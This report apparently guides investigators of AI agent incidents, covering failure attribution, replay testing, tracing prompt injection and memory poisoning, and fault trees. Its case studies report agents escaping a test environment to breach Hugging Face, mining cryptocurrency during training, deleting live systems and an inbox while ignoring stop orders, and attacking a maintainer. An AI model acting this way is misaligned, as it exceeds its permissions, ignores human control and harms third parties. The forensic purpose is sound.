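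The people who labelled the runs had seen the complete record, so a sensible reading of the outputs alone could still be marked wrong. The comparison used GPT-4o, and a newer model might lose more or less accuracy. Even with the complete record, GPT-4o missed the step 70 per cent of the time. For Magentic-One, accuracy was 52 per cent when the decisive step fell in the last third of the run and 8 per cent when it fell in the first third. Bad planning early in a run may not be obvious until something else fails.

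The experiment removed one kind of information from every step, whereas the distributor's transcript of the database deletion is missing everything for eleven minutes. No published accuracy figure covers that situation. If the decisive step happened in the gap, the transcript doesn't contain it, but a model asked to name a step will probably name one anyway, so the investigator should allow "not in the record" as an answer.

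### Whether there is only one faulty step

Most of these tests assume that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) examined that assumption with MP-Bench, a set of 289 logs. Three experts independently read every log and marked each step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60 per cent. One reason is that experts have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. If the agents start by writing code, an expert who expects them to search the web first will see a mistake, but an expert who would also start with code will not.

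Some of this disagreement comes from the design, which let the experts mark as many steps as they liked, and a strict reader marks more than a lenient one. A tighter definition reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. LongRCA Bench asked its annotators for a single step under written rules, and pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3 per cent of the time. In 38.1 per cent of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

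In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are. They ranked steps by how many experts had marked each one, and every model they tried produced a ranking closer to the experts' than a random ranking was. This is good evidence that models read transcripts somewhat as people do, but it doesn't show that the models or the people have found the cause. Two investigators should mark the timeline separately, and the report should include both answers if they differ.

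### Checking a suspected step by running it again

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that an investigator cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. The investigator has to restore the agent and its surroundings to an earlier state, change one thing and let the run continue.

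Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this approach to test 13 recent models on 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model read a failed run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the state just before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent finish, five times. They also reran the original action from the same point five times, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any help. The score is

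repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

In one run, an agent handling a late delivery sent the customer an incomplete email. The models disagreed about where to step in:

| Replacement | Models proposing it | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Send a better email at step 43, worded differently | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
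| Look up an order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Rerunning step 42 unchanged, as a control, succeeded three times in five, as often as the better of the two order look-ups. Five attempts are also very few. If that look-up had made no difference, all three successes would still have come from the runs that used it about one time in 12 by chance. If the best emails had made no difference, a result at least as strong as theirs would occur by chance about one time in 42. An investigator with a real case should run many more attempts.

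Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair, at 51.3 percentage points, but the study was too small to rank the models reliably. There were five failures that no model could repair, possibly because they combined several independent mistakes. Agreement with other models was a poor guide to success at repair. In 87 per cent of cases, GPT-6 Astra picked the step that most other models chose, the highest rate of any model, but it came eighth for repairs.

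Correcting a step can rescue a run that first went wrong earlier. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, where correcting either step can rescue the run. To find the decisive step as Zhang, Yin and colleagues define it, the investigator has to keep testing earlier steps until corrections stop working. The 62 failures were ones that the agents tended to repeat, so a one-off accident will be harder to study this way.

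The restored copy may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states in a simulation where tools failed at random 20 per cent of the time. In 20 of the 24, the restored run diverged from the original, although five copies of each state always agreed with one another. The saved state omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Comparing the copies with each other would not have exposed this, so the investigator first needs to compare an unedited replay with the original transcript.

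### Why the step does not reveal the source of the error

Replaying a run with one step corrected can show that the step was decisive, but not what caused the error there. Suppose replays confirm that step 3 was decisive in the brake-pad case. The planning agent may have read the catalogue correctly and confused pads with boxes, the catalogue tool may have returned the wrong unit, or an attacker may have planted an instruction in the catalogue to enter every quantity in boxes. In all three cases, the agent's message at step 3 would be the same, and replacing it with "order four boxes" would correct the purchase.

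Finding the step where an error occurred does not always reveal its cause, as *Who&When Pro* shows. The collection contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the collection, each run is labelled with the responsible agent, the decisive step and one of 18 types of error in areas such as perception, reasoning and planning. The researchers inserted every error, but the labels assign each one to an agent, so a tool could score 100 per cent without detecting the outside interference.

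The agent's inputs can narrow down the cause. If the catalogue result at step 2 gave the correct unit and contained nothing suspicious, the investigator should look at the planning agent's reasoning, where edited replays can help. If the result was wrong, the investigator should trace the text back to where it entered the system to find out whether the tool, the supplier or an attacker caused the error. A transcript of outputs alone would contain the order for 160 boxes but not the catalogue entry that the agent read before writing it.

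## Testing for a hostile third party

If the catalogue result in the brake-pad case gave the wrong unit, the investigator knows where the error came in but not who put it there, because a supplier's typing mistake and an attacker's edit can produce the same text. Before blaming an outsider, the investigator has to show that somebody interfered and that the agent would have acted differently otherwise.

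### Where an outsider can act

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what agents do, describes an "external attacker" who takes over an agent through hostile text in web pages, tool descriptions or memory, without touching the deployer's infrastructure. The agent then acts from its usual machine under its own account, so the network and login records look normal. Stolen credentials tend to leave the opposite pattern, with an odd login and nothing in the transcript.

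| Where the outsider acts | Model records | Network and identity records | Tool and file records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material the agent reads | Planted text in the input, followed by a change of course | Usually normal | The email, ticket or page at its source |
| Stored memory | Text with no origin in the current session | Usually normal | A memory entry written in an earlier session |
| Retrieved documents | A false or hostile passage in the input | An upload by an unfamiliar account | The document's edit history |
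| Tools and software packages | A tool description that contains instructions | Connections to a new address after installation | A package whose hash differs from the trusted copy |
| The agent's credentials | No matching command | A login from an unfamiliar machine | A command in the service's log that the agent never sent |
| The deployer's account | Instructions that no employee recognises | New keys, devices or locations | Changed permissions or standing instructions |

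In the distributor's case, the database server's log may include the address the deletion command came from. An unfamiliar address would suggest stolen credentials. The agent's usual address would make stolen credentials less likely, although an intruder who had taken over the agent's machine would leave the same entry.

Gruber and Hilgert recommend tracing from the user's message through the agent's reasoning to the tool call. If that chain is broken, the investigator should look at what else the agent had read.

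### Tracing an action to the text behind it

An agent may have read hundreds of passages before doing any damage. Context traceback identifies the passages that contributed most to a particular output. The simplest method removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the output becomes. This fails if an attacker planted the same instruction twice, because removing either copy leaves the other in place.

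Another method gives the model each passage separately, but this misses passages that work only in combination. For example, one support ticket might say that the live database is now called "spare", and another might ask the agent to delete "spare".

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, present a method that scores passages in groups and gradually narrows the search. Suppose the distributor's agent had 64 passages in its context and the investigator wants the two most influential:

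1. Halve the set of passages repeatedly until there are more groups than passages wanted. Here that gives four groups of 16.
2. Score each group by how much it raises the probability of the deletion command.
3. Keep the two groups with the highest scores and discard the others.
4. Halve the remaining groups, which gives four groups of eight, and score again. Continue until each group is a single passage.

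The groups shrink from 16 passages to eight, four, two and one, so the search takes five rounds of four scores, or 20 scores instead of 64. To calculate a score, the method puts the groups in a random order and adds them to the model's input one at a time. If *O* is the output under investigation, the score of group *G* in that order is

*s*(*G*) = P(*O* | earlier groups and *G*) − P(*O* | earlier groups)

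The method repeats this for several orders. In the two-ticket example, adding the second ticket raises the probability sharply if the first is already there and hardly at all if it isn't. Averaging every score would dilute the effect, so TracLLM averages only the highest scores, for example the top 20 per cent.

Wang, Zou and colleagues tested the method on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, they planted the same malicious instruction at five places in documents averaging about 11,000 words. In another, a question-answering system drew on a document store containing five false texts for each question. Wang, Geng and colleagues later ran a faster method on the same tests in *AttnTrace* (2025). Each method had to name five passages. Precision is the share of the named passages that the attacker planted, and recall is the share of the planted passages that the method named.

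| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Recall | Seconds | False documents: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Supply one passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

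The five planted instructions overlapped about six passages on average, so no list of five passages could reach a recall of 1, which would mean including every overlapping passage. Because each copy of the instruction worked on its own, giving the model one passage at a time did as well as TracLLM at finding planted instructions, and it took a hundredth of the time. An investigator who is short of time could reasonably start with this one-passage test.

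TracLLM's extra work should help when texts act together. In a test with two such texts, it found 98 per cent of the passages containing planted instructions and 91 per cent of the false documents. But about three of the five passages it named each time were harmless, because it always named five.

AttnTrace uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that govern how strongly it draws on each word of its input. It averages the five highest weights in each passage and repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of the passages, so that several planted texts are less likely to split the model's attention. Commercial developers don't usually reveal these weights, so Wang, Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in to trace the outputs of other models, including GPT-5.

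AttnTrace was also tested on a real paper whose authors had hidden an instruction telling reviewers' AI systems to praise it. GPT-4o-mini recommended accepting the paper. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search the 18,350-word text and ranked the passage containing the instruction first. Most of these tests involved answers to questions, and the planted text was fairly blatant, so accuracy may be lower for an agent's actions in a real attack.

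Asking the model which text it relied on is easy but unreliable, as the first row of the table shows. An attacker can also plant text that tells the model to cite something else. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation may omit the memory or tool result that led to an action, causing investigators to blame the user's instruction.

### When the responsible text was not logged

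TracLLM always returns the number of passages requested. If the planted ticket reached the distributor's agent during the missing eleven minutes, the method would still return two passages from the surviving record, neither of which was responsible. Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that their method finds the responsible texts under certain idealised conditions, one of which is that those texts are in the context it searches.

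The investigator can guard against this by first running the model several times on the recorded context. If the model never issues the deletion command, the record may be missing something that mattered, or the original action may have been rare. If the model does issue the command, the investigator can remove the flagged passages and run it again. In one of Wang, Geng and colleagues' tests, removing the five passages that AttnTrace flagged cut the attack's success rate from 77 per cent to 1 per cent. If the model issues the command just as often without them, the flagged passages were not necessary, though another copy of the same instruction may remain.

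The stand-in model is useful only for finding suspect passages. The removal test has to use the model that took the action, since a passage that changes Llama's behavior may have no effect on a different model.

### Poisoned documents and memories

Many agents retrieve passages from a document store that can contain millions of texts, too many to test individually. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes that users report a wrong answer together with their question, so a tracing system can search the store for the texts responsible. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes one such system, RAGOrigin. It narrows the search to a few dozen candidates and scores how responsible each one is for the answer. It then separates poisoned texts from harmless ones using a threshold that adapts to the case, so the investigator doesn't have to guess the number of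 poisoned texts in advance.

These methods require a copy of the store from the time of the incident. They also identify a text without showing what its author intended. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, based on a joke on Reddit. Traceback would lead to the joke, but nobody had attacked Google. To show hostility, an investigator would need other evidence, such as an edit history in which an unfamiliar account added the false text shortly before the incident.

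Text in an agent's memory is harder to trace because it may have arrived weeks earlier. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes how text from a web page or code repository can enter an agent's memory, stay there unnoticed and influence a later session. Leong's *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) cites attacks that planted memories through ordinary queries alone. After such an attack, the memory file's history would list the agent as the entry's author, so the investigator would have to find the conversation in which the agent wrote it.

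*MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of memory poisoning, traces the poisoned text by comparing snapshots of the agent's memory from before and after the session in which the text arrived. It then checks whether the agent retrieved the original entry in later sessions or copied its content into new entries. An investigator who deletes only the original entry may therefore leave copies that can still affect the agent.

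Checking entries one at a time can also miss the attack. *MemPoison* (2026) describes memories that each look plausible and do harm only when the agent retrieves them together, as with the two tickets about "spare". Others have no effect until an ordinary event triggers them.

### Why a planted instruction may not be the cause

If the investigator does find a ticket telling the distributor's agent to delete the live database, the agent may have read it and ignored it. When Wang, Geng and colleagues planted three copies of an instruction in each document, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 60 per cent of the time. In the other 40 per cent, the instruction was present but did not have the intended effect.

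An agent can also do what the attacker wanted for another reason. In a test with false documents, Claude Haiku 3.5 gave the attacker's answer to 42 per cent of questions, but it gave the same wrong answer to 10 per cent with no false documents present. If those 10 per cent were also among the 42, the share of the wrong answers that depended on the false documents was

(42 − 10) / 42 ≈ 76 per cent

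For about a quarter of the wrong answers, then, an investigator would have found a false document that made no difference.

Showing that outside text influenced an action isn't enough either, because agents are supposed to use what they read. *AttriGuard* (2026) distinguishes actions caused mainly by the user's instruction, with outside text supplying only facts and details, from actions determined by the outside text itself. *AgentSentry* (2026) points out that the same action can be a legitimate continuation of the user's request or the result of an attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that measures of causal influence can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

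The distributor's engineer had asked the agent to delete test databases, so a harmless file listing those databases would also have strongly influenced its commands. The investigator needs to know whether the agent read the planted ticket before acting, and whether the command contained details found only in the ticket. The most direct test is to run the model again with only the planted sentence removed from the ticket. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), an agent pays a full refund after reading a customer's message that contains a planted demand for one. The investigator would edit that message, not the payment step.

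### Why a clean search may miss an attack

Even a search of the complete input can fail. Wang, Geng and colleagues found that the detector DataSentinel labelled every long document malicious, including clean ones. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, false alarms fell to 6 per cent, but it missed up to 21 per cent of successful injections, depending on the type of attack.

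A partial record may not contain the injected text. The text may have arrived during a gap in the record, or context compaction may have removed it while the agent's summary preserved its effect. An attacker may also have restored the web page after the agent read it. If the scaffolding didn't save the tool's result, investigators who visit the page later won't find the text.

The investigator should therefore record what the search covered so that others can use the finding, as in "No planted instruction in the 212 tickets the agent opened before 2.03 a.m." Writing only "No evidence of an attack" would leave out the eleven minutes that nobody could search. The section on weighing explanations deals with how much a negative search should count.

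### ROME: an apparent intrusion from inside

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers training an experimental coding agent called ROME, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that presents the agent. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic resembling cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated them as a conventional security incident, such as a misconfigured control on outgoing traffic or a compromise from outside.

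The violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model logs for those episodes contained the commands that led to it. In one episode, the agent had opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone there bypass the firewall.

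The commands in the model logs link the traffic to the agent. Matching times alone would have been weaker evidence, because an intruder on the same servers could also have been active during training.

They do not show what prompted the agent to issue those commands. According to the paper, the task prompts did not ask for mining or an outside connection, and the tasks required neither. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. But it does not identify who controlled the outside address, or mention a search for hidden instructions in the code and other material that the agent read. The recurrence of the behaviour doesn't rule out such instructions, because separate training runs could have used the same poisoned material. There is strong evidence against an intruder operating the servers directly, but little against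 hidden instructions beyond the lack of any reported sign of them.

### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a framework for security research. The company did not know which model was involved, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. The disclosure referred throughout to an "attacker", and the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

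Hugging Face's investigators used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They were right that an agent had carried out the intrusion. But the log recorded what the agent did on Hugging Face's machines, and their account doesn't show who started the agent or what instructions it received.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking abilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym. They had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to look for solutions to the test. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several warnings that came before it made the connection:

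| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning inside its research network | Linked it to ExploitGym; saw no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Failure of Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to agents | Found that someone or something had gained administrator access; took the server offline and saved its storage |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
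| 19 July | Unusual account activity involving Artifactory | Linked it to ExploitGym, but not yet to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account | Contacted Hugging Face and compared evidence |

The comparison produced three matches. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. It had also seen the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

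The three matches differed in strength. The agents had begun with credentials that were already exposed on the internet, so two unrelated intruders might have found the same ones. Unrelated intruders could also have used the same storage account, which belonged to somebody else and whose credential was public too. OpenAI's hostname is much harder to explain as a coincidence. Together, the three matches made a common source very likely, and OpenAI then used its records of the test runs to reconstruct which agents had done what.

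OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The trace also depended on luck, because the activity that set off the alert on 19 July targeted OpenAI's own systems and had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents had sent some of their traffic through other companies' services, so an investigator following network addresses from the victim's side could have traced the intrusion to an innocent account holder.

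Victims may not notice an intrusion. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found from the transcripts that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had detected the activity.

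### When people direct the agent

A log of commands can look much the same when a criminal is directing the agent. The security researchers OpenAnalysis investigated an intruder who had taken over a server and installed the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on it to attack other companies. The server's owner copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. According to *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the directory contained full session logs, including the intruder's prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning.

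VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the files documented the compromise of at least 14 companies. The attacker gave high-level goals and the agents worked out the technical steps. A victim's log would therefore have contained mostly the agents' decisions, while the prompts showed that a person had directed the work. If the owner had cleaned the server first, investigators might have lost the prompts.

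In the other two cases, by contrast, ROME's task prompts contained no request for mining, and OpenAI's agents had instructions to solve a test, not to attack Hugging Face. An investigator who has only the victim's records should leave open whether a human directed the agent, however purposeful its behaviour looks.

Attackers may give AI agents few instructions once an operation is running. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. The operator stepped in mainly to edit the files that guided the agents' workflows. In such a case, an investigator needs the edit history of those files as well as the prompts.

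Account records can identify the wrong party. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The service's records would have listed the key's owner as the customer responsible. To clear the owner, an investigator would compare the IP addresses and times of the requests used in the attacks with the company's normal use, and check whether anyone at the company had written the prompts.

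## Testing for faults in the tools, the environment and the set-up

Suppose the search of the distributor's support tickets finds no planted instruction, and the database server's log shows that the deletion command came from the agent's usual address. The investigator must then find out whether the agent had accurate information and why nothing stopped the command. Agents can do this kind of damage without an attacker. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

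### The checks in order

Investigators check the state of the tools first because later activity soon overwrites it. For each important tool result, they compare what the source held at the time, what the tool returned and what the scaffolding passed to the model.

| Source | Tool's result | Model's input | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The source and whoever maintains it |
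| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The tool |
| Right | Right | Wrong or cut short | The scaffolding |
| Right | Right | Right | How the agent read it |

The distributor's source is the file listing the test databases, and the investigator needs a copy from that evening because a colleague may have corrected the file the next morning. Sometimes the fault is missing information. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests keeps it from seeing the customer's order history. Nothing the agent read was false, so the investigator would find the fault only in the tool's error codes.

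The investigator next lists everything that has changed since the agent last did the same job safely, including the model, the scaffolding, the standing instructions, the tools and the servers. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A change made shortly before a failure is only a possible cause until somebody reverses it on a copy of the system and the failure stops.

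For permissions, the investigator compares what the credential allowed, what the deployer thought it allowed and what the task needed. The investigator should find out what it allowed from the service that checks it, because the deployer's documents may repeat any mistake the deployer made. The investigator also needs to know whose credential it was. If the engineer lent the agent a personal one, the server's log may not distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's.

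Outages and stale data are easy to miss because each record may have been correct at the time. An agent working from last week's list could delete a test database that has since gone into live use. After an outage, an agent may repeat a command that had already succeeded. Comparing each record's timestamp with the time of the action should reveal both problems.

Finally, the investigator recovers the agent's exact instructions as they stood that day: the system prompt, the user's messages and any memory or personality files. Backups of those files matter because the transcript may omit direct edits to them.

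### Harm that needs several failures

A fault tree shows which combinations of failures could produce a loss. In the distributor's case, the live database disappears only if all three of these are true:

- *P*: the credential permits the deletion.
- *A*: the server does not hold the command for a person's approval.
- Somebody or something sends the command, by any one of four routes:
  - The file gives the live server's address (*F*) and the agent relies on it (*R*).
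  - A ticket contains a planted instruction (*T*) and the agent obeys it (*O*).
  - The agent picks the live database itself (*M*), through a misreading, a loose instruction or disregard for what the engineer wanted.
  - An intruder uses stolen credentials (*S*).

With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the loss is

*L* = *P* ∧ *A* ∧ [(*F* ∧ *R*) ∨ (*T* ∧ *O*) ∨ *M* ∨ *S*]

Multiplying this out gives four minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations that are enough to cause the loss: *PAFR*, *PATO*, *PAM* and *PAS*. All four contain *P* and *A*, so a narrower credential or an approval step would have saved the database whichever route the command took. For the same reason, finding that the credential was too broad does not help the investigator choose between the routes.

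Engineers often estimate the chance that faults will occur together by multiplying their separate chances, which is valid only if the faults are independent. If one in ten of the distributor's agents has too broad a credential and one in ten lacks an approval step, multiplying gives one in a hundred with both. But if the same hurried engineer set up all the faulty agents, the true figure could be one in ten, and the combination may be due to that engineer's habits rather than bad luck.

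Thomas, an MIT engineer who worked on an alternative method, argues that fault trees overlook flawed requirements, harmful interactions between components and software errors. This fits the distributor's case, where the credential and the server both worked as configured. A tree can include such problems only if the person drawing it thinks of them.

### Why each decision seemed adequate

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP, her model of accidents) to find such faults. CAST treats an accident as a failure of the people, organisations and devices that should have kept a process safe. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists four things to identify for each of them: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the mistaken beliefs behind those actions and the context in which it acted.

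The course works through the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191, whose crew tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and nothing on the aircraft had failed. An investigation that looked only at the last people to act would have blamed the pilots. The CAST analysis found that construction had changed the taxi route, that the crew's chart did not show the change, and that the airline had left a faxed notice out of the crew's flight papers. The only controller was tired and doing two jobs, and the ends of the two runways appeared to overlap when seen from the tower.

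For the distributor, suppose the first check finds the live server's address in the file. Interviews and documents might then produce an analysis like this:

| Who or what | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Why it seemed adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Delete only test databases | Deleted the live one | The file listed it as a test database |
| Engineer | Limit the agent's access | Lent it a credential that could delete anything | The job had gone well for months, and a narrower credential took days to arrange |
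| Operations manager | Decide which actions need approval | Required none for clean-up jobs | Believed that the credential covered only test servers |
| Database team | Keep the file accurate | Moved live data to an old test server without updating the list | Did not know that an agent used the file |
| Scaffolding's supplier | Guard against destructive commands | Shipped the product with confirmation switched off | Customers had complained about interruptions |

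The database team's row may lead to the most useful repair, and an investigator who stopped at the agent or the engineer would not have written it. Saying the team "should have" updated the file would not explain why it didn't. The team had no way of learning that a machine was now using an old list as an instruction.

The agent's row is harder to complete. The MIT course teaches analysts to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. This is a sensible way to avoid hindsight bias about people, but with an agent it presupposes that the harm was a mistake, which is one of the questions the investigation has to answer. Eleven minutes of the transcript are missing, so the agent's reason in the table is only a hypothesis. According to AI Investigations, Ezell and colleagues' framework has a similar gap because it does not cover harm that an agent pursues as a goal.

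### Amazon's Kiro and two descriptions of one outage

In December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four unnamed people who said that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon gave AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

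Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon had also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

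These accounts of the December outage barely conflict. Amazon's published reply does not mention what Kiro did, so it does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. In the fault tree, Amazon named the permission as the cause and the newspaper's sources named the command. A third account, OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), calls the event a malfunction of the AI system and Kiro's changes "unauthorized". The OECD text is AI-generated, and "unauthorized" is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's report that engineers had allowed the changes.

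The newspaper and Amazon disagree more sharply about a second outage. The newspaper reported that this earlier outage involved another Amazon coding tool, and quoted the company as saying that "in both instances" the cause was user error. In its published reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened but did not affect any AWS service that customers use, which is roughly what Amazon had told the newspaper.

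Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment. Whether a competent person would have done so depends on what information Kiro had. Deleting and rebuilding is a routine way to repair a disposable test environment, but it is reckless on a system that customers are using. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Peer review should catch bad commands from both people and agents, so Amazon's decision to require it is little evidence of who was at fault.

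The records that could settle the matter are not public. AWS wrote an internal report but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon has not published Kiro's transcript, instructions or access settings either. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it, while some employees who spoke to the newspaper doubted the company's push to have 80 per cent of developers use AI for coding every week. In a later dispute about outages on its shopping site, Amazon went beyond the last actor, as CAST recommends, by saying that its own systems had let a user error do more damage than it should have.

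### What a misconfiguration leaves open

A misconfiguration can explain how an agent was able to do harm without showing whether the agent acted acceptably. For example, the distributor's agent might use an overbroad credential to delete a database. In one possible transcript, the file and the server's label both mark the database as a test copy. In another, the agent reads the label "production", sees a customer's order from one minute earlier and deletes the database anyway. The credential is a fault in both cases, but only in the second did the agent ignore a clear warning.

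An agent can't ask about every step, so it has to infer some of its limits from its access. The agent's developer might therefore argue that permissions are how a deployer tells an agent what it may do. But the distributor's agent also had an instruction that covered only test databases, and its wider access didn't authorize it to go beyond them.

A narrower credential would have prevented the loss in both versions, but the second agent could still misuse access that its job requires. The investigator should therefore record separate findings on access and conduct. Anthropic did this after its misconfigured Claude tests, judging the models' behaviour misaligned even though the set-up was faulty.

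### The OpenClaw inbox and the lost instruction

In the OpenClaw inbox deletion, the suspected fault is in how the product managed its memory. Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director, had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and not to act until she said so. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says that this had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction.

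This explanation is plausible. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue had put the rule only in the chat, where compaction could remove it, and not in the memory file, which survives compaction. The agent was already archiving old email from other accounts at her request. If the summary kept that job but dropped the rule, the agent could easily have gone on to do the same in the new inbox.

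But in Yue's comparison, the real inbox differed in its messages as well as its size. She also raised another possible cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed some. She had not yet worked that part out. News outlets have often repeated the compaction explanation without that doubt, though AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* attributes it to her.

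Compaction also does not explain everything that happened. The screenshot Willison describes shows Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6.01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03, while the agent kept running commands. These messages were new, so an earlier compaction could not have removed them. They may have waited in a queue without reaching the model, or the model may have received them and carried on. Tom's Hardware reports readers' claims that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but none of these messages was just that word. The scaffolding's log should show whether and when each message reached the model.

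Yue later asked the agent what had happened, given her order not to act without approval, and it admitted breaking the rule and apologised. If her question repeated the order, the agent could have made that admission without having had the order in its context when it deleted the emails.

To test Yue's explanation, an investigator would first need the compaction summary. If the summary still contained the rule, the explanation would be wrong. If the rule was missing, the investigator could replay the session from that point in four versions, with and without the rule and with and without any remaining "be proactive" lines. If the deletions happened only when the rule was missing and those lines were present, both conditions were necessary. No one has published such a test.

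### The Matplotlib attack and the hidden deployer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking him personally. Nobody knew who had deployed the agent or what instructions it had.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) uses the agent's public activity record on GitHub, which hosts the project, to show that the agent worked for 59 hours, day and night, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work. But the record could look the same if someone had told the agent, before the session or during its first eight hours, to hit back at critics.

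The operator later came forward anonymously and, according to Shambaugh, described the project as a social experiment run with OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and said they had sent mostly short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". One sentence in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing, but an investigator would need to confirm this with the operator.

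The operator also released SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, to call things out and to champion free speech. Other instructions barred the agent from being unpleasant or leaking private information, and allowed everything else. The file also had a line inviting the agent to edit it, and the operator could not say when some of the combative lines had appeared. Without earlier versions, nobody can tell which lines the agent wrote.

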